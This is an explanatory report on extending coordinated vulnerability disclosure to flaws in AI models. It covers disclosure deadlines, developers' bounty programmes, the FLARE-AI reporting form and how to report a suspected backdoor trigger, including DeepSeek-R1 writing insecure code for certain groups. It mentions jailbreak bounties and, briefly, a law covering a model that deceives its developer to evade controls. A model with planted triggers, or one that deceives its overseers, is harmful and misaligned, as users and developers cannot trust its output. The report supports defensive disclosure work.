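Until October 2000, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors, kept quiet about flaws that vendors had not fixed. Some well-known bug hunters gave companies only a few hours' notice before publishing a working exploit, according to an article carried by Information Security News that month. Supporters of secrecy argued that publishing an unfixed flaw reveals it to attackers, while supporters of full disclosure said that vendors neglected problems nobody else knew about and left their customers running faulty software.

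Keeping software flaws secret worked poorly. Researchers at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). Attackers were also finding many of the same flaws independently, so secrecy didn't keep users safe.

CERT/CC (2000) announced that, as a compromise, it would tell the vendor first and then publish the vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. The policy took effect on 9 October of that year. Project Zero still uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for the older arrangement, in which the vendor sets the date. This report uses the term as CERT/CC does, for the whole practice, including cases with a deadline.

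### From discovery to joint publication

Two international standards describe the vendor's side of the work. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the investigation and repair in between. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* adapts the phases of ISO/IEC 30111 to what the centre has seen in real cases. A typical case goes as follows:

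1. A finder discovers a vulnerability, which the guide defines as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy.
2. The finder reports it privately to the vendor or a coordinator, with enough detail to reproduce it.
3. The vendor acknowledges the report. The guide has no separate phase for this, but cases can stall here because some vendors have no established way to receive reports. If a vendor stays silent, CERT/CC tries to warn the companies that build on its product, sends the vendor a reminder and then publishes.
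4. The vendor's analysts check the report and decide how urgent it is.
5. The vendor develops and tests a fix, and the reporter confirms that it works.
6. Everyone publishes on an agreed date, and users install the fix. CERT/CC typically shows its draft to the vendor and the reporter one to two weeks earlier, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

During a software disclosure case, the participants keep asking what they should do about the problem and who else needs to know. The case ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody else to tell. A case about an unexplained finding in a model may never end, because the cause can stay unknown while people go on using the model.

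### The deadlines in force

CERT/CC still uses a 45-day disclosure deadline. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls this already "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation and argues that a shorter one wouldn't realistically help. CERT/CC will publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system. When vendors disagree with its assessment, it also publishes their statements, which would be valuable in a dispute over a model.

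Project Zero gives vendors longer. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If the patch reaches users on day f, the details become public on day P:

P = f + 30, if f ≤ 90

P = 120, if 90 < f ≤ 104 and Project Zero has granted a grace period

P = 90, in all other cases

If a vendor patches a flaw on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details on day 77, which gives users 30 days to install the patch. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor has seven days to patch it instead of 90. Project Zero has made exceptions in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest, for the processor design flaws Spectre and Meltdown, took 216 days.

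| Organisation | Default deadline | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Usually shorter |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 if the vendor has released a patch | 7 days, plus 30 if the vendor has released a patch |
| Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from finders and reports them | 120 days | Case by case |
| OpenAI, when it reports flaws in others' software | None | May publish without consent |

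The main reason for any disclosure deadline is that others may already know about the flaw. Google (2015) argued that attackers invest far more in finding flaws than defenders do, so sophisticated attackers often already know about a flaw in a prominent product. This reason applies to the shipping feature only if someone planted it, since whoever did so has known the trigger from the start. If the model picked up the behaviour from angry reviews, perhaps nobody but the finder knows about it.

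Project Zero also argues that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers little, because its reports usually describe one part of an attack and the rest takes skilled work. This argument applies less well to models, because a trigger can be the whole attack and anyone can type it. The danger still depends on what the trigger does. A phrase that makes a coding assistant insert security holes is useful to a criminal. If a shipping company's name triggers bad delivery estimates, knowing this is much less useful to criminals than to the company's customers.

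In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing reports before publishing any details. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor, the product, the reporting date and the deadline. Announcing the trial, Willis (2025) explained that a fix often passes through several companies, so a chip maker may repair a driver months before a phone maker includes the repair in its own update. He calls this delay the "upstream patch gap" and hopes that early notice will lead downstream companies to press for the fix. By default the team does not share full reports with affected third parties, because it has seen sharing them cause leaks and slower patches.

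Google Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, was last updated on 3 November 2026. The trial was still running then, and the 90-day deadline had not changed. A report sent to Apple on 30 October has a deadline of 28 January 2027. Six reports were past their deadlines without a fix, and five of those were about Google's own Android or Pixel products. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) pointed out that Google gains when confidence in its competitors' products falls, so the team has to hold Google to the same standard. The five overdue reports on Google's products partly address that concern. Another commenter thought that 90 days might now be too long, since AI systems are good at working out a flaw from its patch.

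The same kind of early warning about an open-weight model could help the makers of derived models without revealing the trigger. But Willis defends the trial partly on the grounds that people are no longer surprised or alarmed that vulnerabilities exist, which isn't true of suspected backdoors. A notice that someone has reported "a suspicious feature" in a named company's model would read as an accusation, even without any details.

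### OpenAI as reporter and recipient

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software. OpenAI keeps reports private at first and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it does not commit to a timeline. It also reserves the right to publish without consent if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if the vendor is unresponsive or "has not acted with appropriate diligence", or if publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public interest. OpenAI decides when these broad grounds apply.

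OpenAI gives some people who report to it much less freedom. It and Anthropic run bounty programmes for prompts that get models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, researchers must be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they may not share findings with outsiders without express consent. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, says the labs set their own timelines for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

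OpenAI has good reasons to keep working instructions for a weapon secret, and the restriction doesn't cover every way of reporting to the company. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 reporting systems and listed OpenAI's vulnerability programme on Bugcrowd as allowing public disclosure. OpenAI can decide that a slow vendor has forfeited its right to confidentiality, but according to Gleave, a researcher in the weapons programme can't do the same if OpenAI does nothing.

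### Confirming a finding and repairing a model

One demonstration is often enough to validate a software report, but not a finding like CrowdStrike's. A developer who ran the Tibet prompt once would probably get code with no vulnerability, and even a vulnerable answer would be weak evidence. A developer who tries a prompt a few times and sees nothing wrong can therefore reject a correct report in good faith.

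A developer that accepts the finding may have no faulty line of code to correct, because the feature came from training that adjusted billions of numbers together. For a model behind an API, the quickest remedy is to go back to an earlier version, which only helps if that version doesn't have the same problem. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluation found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

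The developer could also remove the cause and train again, but in this case nobody knows the cause, and repeating a large training run is very expensive. It could train the existing model on good answers about the company, which may hide the behaviour without removing it. Or it could edit the weights directly. If d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, the developer can replace each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

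W′ = W − d dᵀW

The subtracted term is the part of W's output that lies along d, so the edited matrix can no longer produce output in that direction. The edit takes little compute, but it also removes any legitimate use the model makes of the direction, perhaps including its ability to recognise the company at all. It may not work, as Antoun and colleagues found with many of Gaperon's features.

CSET's *Securing AI*, an older report from a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that fixes for machine-learning systems would be slower and less complete than software patches, and that more of the burden would shift from vendors to users. Slower fixes make a fixed 90-day deadline awkward, because a host can put a filter in front of a model within days, but retraining may take longer than the deadline allows. The nearest precedents are Project Zero's exception for Spectre and Meltdown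 and CERT/CC's extra time for changes to standards, which both allow for repairs that are hard because of how the product is built. A researcher could ask for a quick mitigation by the usual deadline and allow longer for the repair itself.

The reporter's check in step five also becomes harder. If the developer has trained the model to behave well on the exact prompts in the report, rerunning them will show a success even if the feature remains. The reporter should leave some prompts out of the report and use them to test the new version, along with misspellings and translations of the trigger.

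### What a fix can mean for released weights

An open-weight developer can publish a better model but can't recall copies of the old one. Casper and O'Brien's paper gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when they wrote. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, existing copies would still work, and a replacement would help only the people who switched to it.

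| Remedy | Who it helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| New release | People who download the replacement | Old copies and the models built on them |
| Warning on the download page | People who read the page before using the model | Users who never return to it, and customers of products that contain the model |
| Filter supplied with the weights | Hosts and companies that install it | Anyone running the bare weights |
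| Withdrawal | People who have not downloaded the model yet | Old copies, including any that others upload elsewhere |

Withdrawing a model is more useful than it might seem. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner. Most people eventually move to newer models, but those who don't may be running the old one inside a product that nobody has updated for years.

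A filter could protect users from the shipping feature by, for example, replacing the company's name with a neutral placeholder before the prompt reaches the model and restoring it in the answer. This only works if the finder has identified the trigger and the people running the model hear about it. Experts on open-weight models usually have a low opinion of filters because anyone who has the weights can switch them off, as AISI and Casper and colleagues both point out. But both are mostly concerned with misuse, where the user wants the harmful output. The shipping feature harms the user, who has no reason to disable the filter, and AISI does say that such safeguards can protect against accidental harm.

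Derived models also have an upstream patch gap, and it is harder to close than in software. Suppose a developer releases weights W₀ and another company trains them further, so that its model's weights are W₀ + Δ. The original developer then releases repaired weights W₀′. The company could add its changes to these and use W₀′ + Δ, but Δ came from training the old weights, so the combination might bring back the bad behaviour or damage something else. The company has to test the combination thoroughly or repeat its training. A phone maker that receives a repaired driver also has to test it, but the repair is a specific change to specific code.

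Releasing a replacement can also reveal the flaw. Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to disclosure, because attackers study patches to learn what they fix. Anyone with both sets of weights can likewise compare W₀ with W₀′, using methods such as Jiralerspong and Bricken's shared dictionary. This is much less exact than reading a code patch, particularly if the new release includes many other changes. But attackers who succeed can use what they learn against old copies indefinitely. A quiet fix therefore offers less protection for open weights than for an API, where the old version is no longer available once the developer replaces it.

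### Identifiers and the CVE programme

Software vendors, coordinators and users track a flaw by its number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The number helps them recognise when two reports describe the same flaw and lets a company check whether it uses an affected version. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, some of which are vendors, assign the numbers. CERT/CC prefers those vendors to number flaws in their own products, but it will assign a number itself if an affected vendor declines. So a developer's refusal is not necessarily final if the finding is eligible.

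It is doubtful that a suspicious, unexplained feature in a model would qualify for a CVE number. The CVE programme's AI working group has drafted a playbook on when to assign numbers to vulnerabilities in AI systems. According to minutes of the CVE Board, the playbook covers problems such as prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing, and deserialisation bugs, where loading a model file can run malicious code. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves.

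NVIDIA, which sells AI hardware and publishes models, argues more forcefully for this boundary in a post for developers. It says CVE numbers should generally apply to applications and frameworks, not models. It classes poisoned data and tampered weights as supply-chain problems for other tracking systems, and bias and memorised data as statistical properties that application builders have to work around. The shipping feature would be a supply-chain problem if someone planted it and a statistical property if the model learned it by accident. The researcher still can't tell which description is right, but on NVIDIA's view the feature gets no CVE number either way.

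NVIDIA compares a flawed model application to SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands in an input field. The fault there lies with the application, which should have checked the input, and not with SQL, the database language. The analogy fits many prompt injections but not the shipping feature. In that case the user has entered an ordinary question, so checking it would show nothing wrong, and the fault, if it is one, is in the model's weights.

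NVIDIA has a stronger argument when it says that it would be hard to define what an identifier covers. A software advisory lists the versions that contain the faulty code, but every derivative of a model contains altered versions of the original weights. The behaviour may be stronger in one derivative, absent from another and present in a third only after quantisation. Someone would have to test each derivative and decide how strong the behaviour must be for it to count as affected. This is a reason to publish a test alongside any identifier, so that people can check their own copies.

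The Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent organisation, has been considering this problem for years. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) used a thought experiment to ask what would happen if flaws in machine learning received identifiers. Spring wrote in a summary of the work that academic researchers knew these flaws well but had no clear way to communicate with the people who deploy and manage the systems. Identifiers might start to provide one. The gap remained in mid-2025, when Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and found that AI researchers knew even less about coordinators such as CERT/CC than about the developers' own reporting channels.

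### When the developer wants the behaviour

Software disclosure also assumes that the vendor wants the flaw fixed. A vendor may be embarrassed or slow to act, but once it accepts that its server leaks passwords, it wants to stop the leak. A model's developer, however, may want the behaviour that worries the finder, as with Gaperon's language-switching phrases and perhaps the party-alignment feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

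When a software vendor says that a report is invalid or that it won't fix the problem, Project Zero publishes the technical details at once, marks the report "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of the vendor's answer. It reasons that a vendor who denies that something is a security flaw has no grounds for asking others to keep it secret. The team says that this policy has made vendors assess its reports more carefully.

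This rule would work well for the party-alignment feature. If Alibaba replied that the feature was intended, the finder could publish that answer with the evidence and let readers judge it. The rule is riskier when the developer is mistaken. A developer that wrongly dismissed a trigger for insecure code as random variation would release the finder from any duty to wait, putting its users at risk. Before publishing, the finder should offer to repeat the test with the developer or ask an outside expert to examine the disagreement. If the developer planted a harmful feature, a private report may give it time to hide the evidence.

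### The UK proposal for safeguard flaws

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI have tried to adapt software disclosure to one class of model flaw, the safeguard bypass, which is a prompt or technique that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a joint post published by AISI in September 2025, they considered how far approaches from cybersecurity could help. According to Professional Security, they started from the NCSC's existing Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit and proposed practices for bounty and disclosure programmes. They also drew on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to break AI agents.

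Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises recommendations from the NCSC and AISI. A developer should define the scope clearly so that participants know what counts as success, address known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs. They also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left several hard questions open, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, and how public a programme should be.

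Software disclosure's advice on tracking and reproduction suits unexplained findings well, but its advice on scope does not. That advice works for bypasses, which break rules the developer has already written down. Nobody would have thought to write a rule about spreadsheet formulas for one shipping company, so a programme that accepts only listed failures would reject a report about them. Developers could avoid this by adding a category for reproducible behaviour that looks harmful and has no known explanation.

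### Extending the old practice or building a new one

Supporters of the existing software disclosure system can point to its use for AI flaws. In July 2026 Carnegie Mellon announced that FLARE-AI, a shared form for reporting AI flaws, would send reports to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses for software cases. Specialists from CERT/CC and the institute's AI Security Incident Response Team review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. A new institution would need years to gain the same staff, contacts and trust.

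The case for a separate process starts with how the problem is defined. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as involving a violation of *security* policy. FLARE-AI uses the broader term "flaw", which also covers violations of policies on safety and other undesirable effects, with or without an attacker. The shipping feature is clearly a flaw but only arguably a vulnerability. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, argue that flaws in machine-learning models differ enough from software vulnerabilities to need a specialised approach. They propose a parallel framework called coordinated flaw disclosure, with an independent panel to settle disputes. Such a panel could help when a finder and a developer have run the same test and disagree about whether the difference matters. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, also call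 for a new standard. They write on behalf of a paper's 34 authors, who come from fields including security, law and machine learning.

Vendors' policies suggest that software disclosure practice isn't reaching AI models yet. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 16% of vendors specified which AI issues were in or out of scope, 44% didn't discuss AI at all, and 39% either dismissed AI-related reports or had no way to receive any. Only 17% accepted reports of hallucinations (confident but false answers), and a busy analyst could easily mistake the shipping company's wrong delivery estimates for hallucinations.

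The two camps disagree less than their proposals suggest. FLARE-AI uses the new definition but delivers its reports through the existing software disclosure process, and its lead author, Shayne Longpre, is among those calling for a new standard. The existing process already handles private notice, contact with several companies at once, deadlines and joint publication, and there is little reason to rebuild these for models. It lacks a standard of proof for behaviour that appears only some of the time, someone to judge disputes over that proof, and a way to close a case when no complete fix exists. All three could be added to CERT/CC's process, but CERT/CC doesn't have to take every report. It decides mainly by a flaw's scope and severity and by whether it can help, and a researcher with an unexplained finding may be unable to establish either scope or severity. Whether or not CERT/CC takes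 the case, it recommends that she try to work directly with the vendor before publishing.

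## Choosing who receives the report

Contacting the developer first usually makes sense, because usually only the developer has the training data and checkpoints that could explain the finding. But another company may be running the affected copy of the model, others may have built products on it, and many developers' reporting forms exclude this kind of report. The researcher who found the shipping-company feature therefore has to work out who could make use of an incomplete result.

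| Recipient | What it can do without knowing the cause | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Search the training data, compare checkpoints, retrain | May dismiss the report, or may be responsible |
| Host of the files or of a running service | Check which copy and settings it offers; add a filter or warning; remove files | Usually has no training records |
| Makers of derived models | Test their own versions and warn customers | Often individuals who are hard to reach |
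| Coordinator | Contact several companies and agree one publication date | May decline a case that isn't clearly about security |
| Government AI institute | Repeat the tests with its own experts | Cannot order a repair |
| Regulator | Demand records or impose penalties, where the law allows | Usually needs an incident or a breach of the law |
| Incident database | Keep a public record that others can search | May publish the finding |
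| Trusted fellow researcher | Repeat the work and suggest innocent explanations | Has no more access than she does |

Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of n recipients has an independent probability q of leaking the trigger, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each organisation independently has a 2% chance of leaking the report (an illustrative figure), telling three creates a 6% chance of a leak, and telling twelve creates a 22% chance. The researcher can reduce the risk by sending most of them a general description and giving the trigger only to those who need it for a test or a filter.

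### What the large developers accept

Most developers' public forms belong to bounty programmes, which pay for security holes and define them narrowly. The table gives the likely response to two findings when the finder has no working attack to show.

| Developer | Wrong delivery estimates after a company's name | Insecure code after a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside the bounty, but welcome by email | Outside the bounty, but welcome by email |
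| OpenAI | Doubtful | Possible, case by case |
| Google | Outside the bounty | Probably outside the bounty |
| Meta | Probably outside the bounty | Arguable, as a security issue |

Anthropic's public bug bounty policy, dated May 2026, excludes "model content and responses". Anthropic also requires a working proof of concept and may close theoretical reports from automated scanners, so a scanner's alarm would not be enough. Compromises involving an insider earn no reward, although an insider is one possible source of a backdoor. However, Anthropic asks people to email it about safety issues and "similar concerns", with enough detail to replicate them, and an unexplained finding fits that description well. The bounty page and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, give different email addresses for such concerns, so a finder can write to both.

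Anthropic's separate safety bounty is the wrong place to report this kind of finding. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of prompts, and focuses mainly on those that reveal detailed information about biological threats. Its non-disclosure agreement covers even the jailbreaks Anthropic has already fixed.

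OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty in March for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It mostly covers agents (models that take actions through software tools), leaks of proprietary information and abuse of accounts. OpenAI requires attacks in which hostile text hijacks a user's agent to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. That threshold applies only to hijacking, but a finder should expect questions about any behaviour that appears less often, such as DeepSeek-R1's 27.2% rate of insecure code.

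OpenAI will also consider other flaws case by case if they have a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A finder who doesn't know the cause will struggle to name a discrete repair, but she could suggest a discrete mitigation, such as a filter that replaces the company's name, and say that it doesn't fix the cause. Choosing the wrong form shouldn't matter much, because OpenAI's staff can move reports between the safety and security programmes.

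A version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* from before the company's current AI programme mentioned backdoors by name. It accepted behaviour that an attacker could reliably trigger, provided that Google owned and operated the model and the output changed a victim's account or data. An open-weight Google model on a researcher's own computer would not have qualified because Google wasn't operating it. Wrong delivery estimates would not have qualified either, because they don't change a victim's account or data.

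In October 2025 Google announced an AI bug bounty that excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google asks people to report these problems through the reporting functions in its products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. That doesn't help someone who has downloaded a model and runs it outside Google's products.

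Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* defended the earlier exclusion of jailbreaks partly by arguing that they usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. It also found duplicates hard to identify, which matters in a programme that pays only the first reporter. The argument about sessions is reasonable for a user who deliberately breaks the model's rules, but much weaker for the shipping feature, which affects ordinary users.

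Meta wants reports of "integral privacy or security issues" in its language models, such as ways to extract training data. A trigger that makes a model write insecure code might qualify, but bad delivery estimates probably wouldn't. The finder should state the security consequence in the opening lines, because Meta's staff reject most reports. In 2024, Meta received nearly 10,000 reports across all its products and paid for nearly 600, or about 6% (*Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024*, 2025).

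These channels are poorly suited to what outsiders can examine. A researcher needs the weights to find an internal feature, but most of the rules concern products and services that the developer runs. Anthropic has the most welcoming channel of the four, but outsiders can't inspect the weights of its Claude models, so they could report only suspicious behaviour.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral release many of the models whose internals outsiders can study, but there is less guidance on how to report to them. The FLARE-AI survey by Longpre and colleagues included no form from the three, and none took part in its consultation. DeepSeek-R1's model card, the description published with the weights, invites people to email questions or raise a public issue. Email is the better choice because a public issue would reveal the trigger to everyone. The finder should first send any of these developers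 a short message that names the model and the general type of problem, and asks for a private contact who handles findings about model behaviour. She can send the trigger once somebody suitable replies.

A finder should read a programme's disclosure terms before submitting anything, because they may limit whom she can tell next. Anthropic asks finders not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability to a third party until it gives written permission. It isn't clear whether this applies to an emailed concern that the bounty excludes, so a finder who plans to contact a host or coordinator should ask Anthropic first. Anthropic promises never to restrict reports about similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services.

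### Hosts and makers of derived models

A company that runs the model can often act before the developer finds the cause. It can check its system prompt and the numerical precision of its copy, which caused R1-1776's refusals, or put a filter in front of the model.

A site that distributes the files needs different information, starting with the exact file names and their checksums. A checksum is a short string calculated from a file's contents, so the site can use it to find identical copies even if somebody has renamed them. It won't find derived models this way, because further training or quantisation changes the file's contents.

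Model pages on Hugging Face often name the base model, and the site uses these labels to list a model's descendants. The list is incomplete because it depends on what uploaders declare, but it gives the researcher somewhere to start. She can download the most popular descendants, run her test on them privately, and write only to the makers of those that show the behaviour. This takes some computing time but avoids giving the trigger to dozens of people whose models are unaffected. A model page's discussion section is public, so she shouldn't send her report there. She will need help from the original developer or a coordinator to reach companies that have built on the weights privately.

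The feature may also appear in models with no common ancestor. Ruth Appel, quoted in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, says that flaws in one AI system often turn up in others with similar training data or architectures. If angry customer reviews caused the shipping feature, any developer that trained on the same reviews might have the same problem. Lauren McIlvenny, a FLARE-AI project adviser quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, says shared problems often go unnoticed because the person who spots a problem in one model is not "looking across all the vendors and third-party integrators".

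The first developer to receive a report probably won't warn the others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, and Anthropic asks finders to send a separate report to each affected organisation. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Appel and colleagues have proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to track known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them.

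### Coordinators and the FLARE-AI form

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found large differences in what the systems offer:

- Three of the 12 accept anonymous reports: CERT/CC, the AI Incident Database and a disclosure form run by Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) closed the programme behind its form to new reports in May and now sends people to its bug bounty, so that entry may be out of date.
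- Nine provide a way to make a report public. The exceptions are OpenAI's form for reporting content, the form of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems.
- Eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations. Three public databases and OpenAI's content form do not.
- The forms range from 7 fields, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page, to 53 for MITRE ATLAS.

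A long form isn't necessarily worse, since most forms omit details that recipients need. Developers told the team that they need to know the model, its version and how the finder accessed it, but most forms have a field only for the model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the finding or soon will, although recipients consider this critical for setting priorities. A finder who uses any other form should include that information anyway.

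CERT/CC is the most natural coordinator for an unexplained finding that affects several companies, provided it accepts the case. CISA's form is for security incidents, so the shipping feature wouldn't belong there. 0din, Mozilla's bounty platform for AI flaws, recommends that researchers begin with a short abstract and a list of affected models, which lets a finder gauge its interest without sending the trigger. Under its published rules, 0din decides within three business days whether the flaw is in scope. Its list of covered models includes open-weight ones such as BLOOM, but its scope notes deal with problems such as jailbreaks and leaked prompts, so an unexplained feature may be a poor fit.

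The team designed FLARE-AI to feed these systems from a single form, which begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the report involve child sexual abuse material?
2. Has harm already occurred?
3. Could someone with bad intent use the flaw?

If the answer on abuse material is yes, the system rejects the report and directs the person to specialised authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types. A flaw that has caused harm is a security incident if someone could misuse it and a real-world incident if not. A flaw that has not yet caused harm is a vulnerability if someone could misuse it and a hazard if not.

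The reporter then fills in at least six required fields, and up to 30 in total. FLARE-AI produces a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw. It doesn't need to store the report, and reporters can download the file and send it themselves. They may have to for now, because FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations when it launched as a demonstration in July 2026.

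### Filing the DeepSeek-R1 finding

CrowdStrike published its finding about DeepSeek-R1 before FLARE-AI launched, but applying the form to it shows how a report is handled when the cause of the behavior is unknown. The question about abuse material is easy to answer. The question about harm is also easy, because CrowdStrike generated the insecure code in its own tests and reported no victim.

The question about bad intent is harder to answer. An attacker who knew about the effect could look for Tibetan or Uyghur organisations that build their websites with R1 and expect to find more security holes. That justifies answering yes, which classifies the report as a vulnerability. But the attacker can't trigger the behaviour, because the organisation's own developer does that by describing the customer. Someone who answered no for that reason would file the report as a hazard. Either answer is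 defensible, but the choice affects which follow-up questions appear and where the system suggests sending the report. CrowdStrike would have done best to answer yes and include an explanation in the description.

The form handles most of the evidence well. CrowdStrike could have named the raw weights as the affected system, added its vulnerability rates as statistical evidence, and attached its prompts. It could also have rated severity separately for individuals and for society, which suits an effect that is small in any one answer but repeatedly affects the same groups. The form is less clear about how to report the smaller Llama-based model with a similar bias. During the consultation, researchers were unsure whether to select every affected model or describe the spread some other way, so it would have been sensible for CrowdStrike to list both models by name.

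Reporters can easily write "cause unknown" in the free-text description, and the opening questions don't require them to accuse anyone. This is harder in the section on "responsible factors", where reporters can say whether training data, feedback or a system prompt produced the flaw. Academic reviewers objected that outsiders often can't know this, and suggested making such fields optional and asking for a best assessment. The designers added "unknown" options for questions that require specialist knowledge. CrowdStrike should have selected "unknown" if the form offered it, or left the field blank, and put its theory about political training in the description. If it had selected "training data", a database could have recorded a guess as a fact and lost the caveats.

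The fields about attackers fit worst. A sample report in the paper includes entries for the attacker's resources and objectives. In the DeepSeek case there may be no attacker, or the attacker may be the developer, and those entries leave no room to record that doubt. Filling them in with an invented attacker would make the report less accurate, even if it looked more complete.

At the final step, the form preselects recipients, including the developer of the named model, and the reporter chooses which to keep. A finder who isn't ready to contact the developer must check that list carefully. She should also deselect the public incident databases during an embargo. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects incidents that news organisations have already covered, so reporting to it belongs near the end of the disclosure process. She would still have to warn the makers of derived models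 mostly by hand. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that spread through fine-tuning as work for future versions of FLARE-AI.

### Governments and regulators

Laws on AI incidents mostly require companies to report and give outsiders fewer options. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, unusually requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers. But it covers only "critical safety incidents" involving models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold many open-weight models don't reach. Such incidents include tampering with weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk.

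SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A hidden objective could meet that description if someone noticed it in ordinary use, but probably not if a researcher drew it out with carefully chosen prompts. The shipping feature clearly doesn't qualify.

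In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to those authorities. The AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models. Companies that build such models into their own systems, known as downstream providers, have a formal right under the Act to complain to the office. An outside researcher could write to it informally, but a company whose product contains the affected model would be in a stronger position. An independent scientific panel can also alert the office to models it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare submissions for the AI Office or other regulators, though some organisations that receive its reports can forward them.

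The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models, often in cooperation with developers. They are therefore better able than most recipients to repeat a difficult experiment or find the right person at a company. Neither is a regulator, and neither has to take on an outsider's case. The researcher should send a summary without the trigger and ask whether the institute wants the rest.

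### Deciding whom to tell, and in what order

Who should receive the report depends on how the finder can access the model, how many models are affected, how urgent the problem is and whether they trust the developer.

1. If she can reach the model only through an API, she should write to the company that runs the service. If that company didn't build the model, she should ask it to help bring in the developer. With open weights, she should write to the developer and list the main hosts and derived models, in case she needs them later.
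2. If only one model is affected, the developer may be the only company she needs to tell. If derived models show the same behaviour, their makers should hear once the developer has had a chance to confirm it. If unrelated developers are affected, she should ask a coordinator to handle the case, because any one of them could otherwise publish early and expose the others.
3. If people are already being hurt, or a stranger could easily use the trigger to hurt them, she should contact the developer, the main hosts and a coordinator on the same day. Otherwise she can give the developer about a week to acknowledge the report before she contacts anyone else. Anthropic promises an acknowledgement within three business days, so a week is not demanding.
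4. If she has specific reasons to suspect the developer, she should have a trusted researcher repeat the work and speak to a coordinator before she contacts the company. A strange feature is not a sufficient reason by itself.

For the shipping feature, this procedure gives a short list of recipients. The weights are open, but she has found the behaviour in only one model, the harm is modest, and there is no evidence yet that the developer is responsible. She should have a colleague check the result, report it privately to the developer, and test the most popular derived models while she waits.

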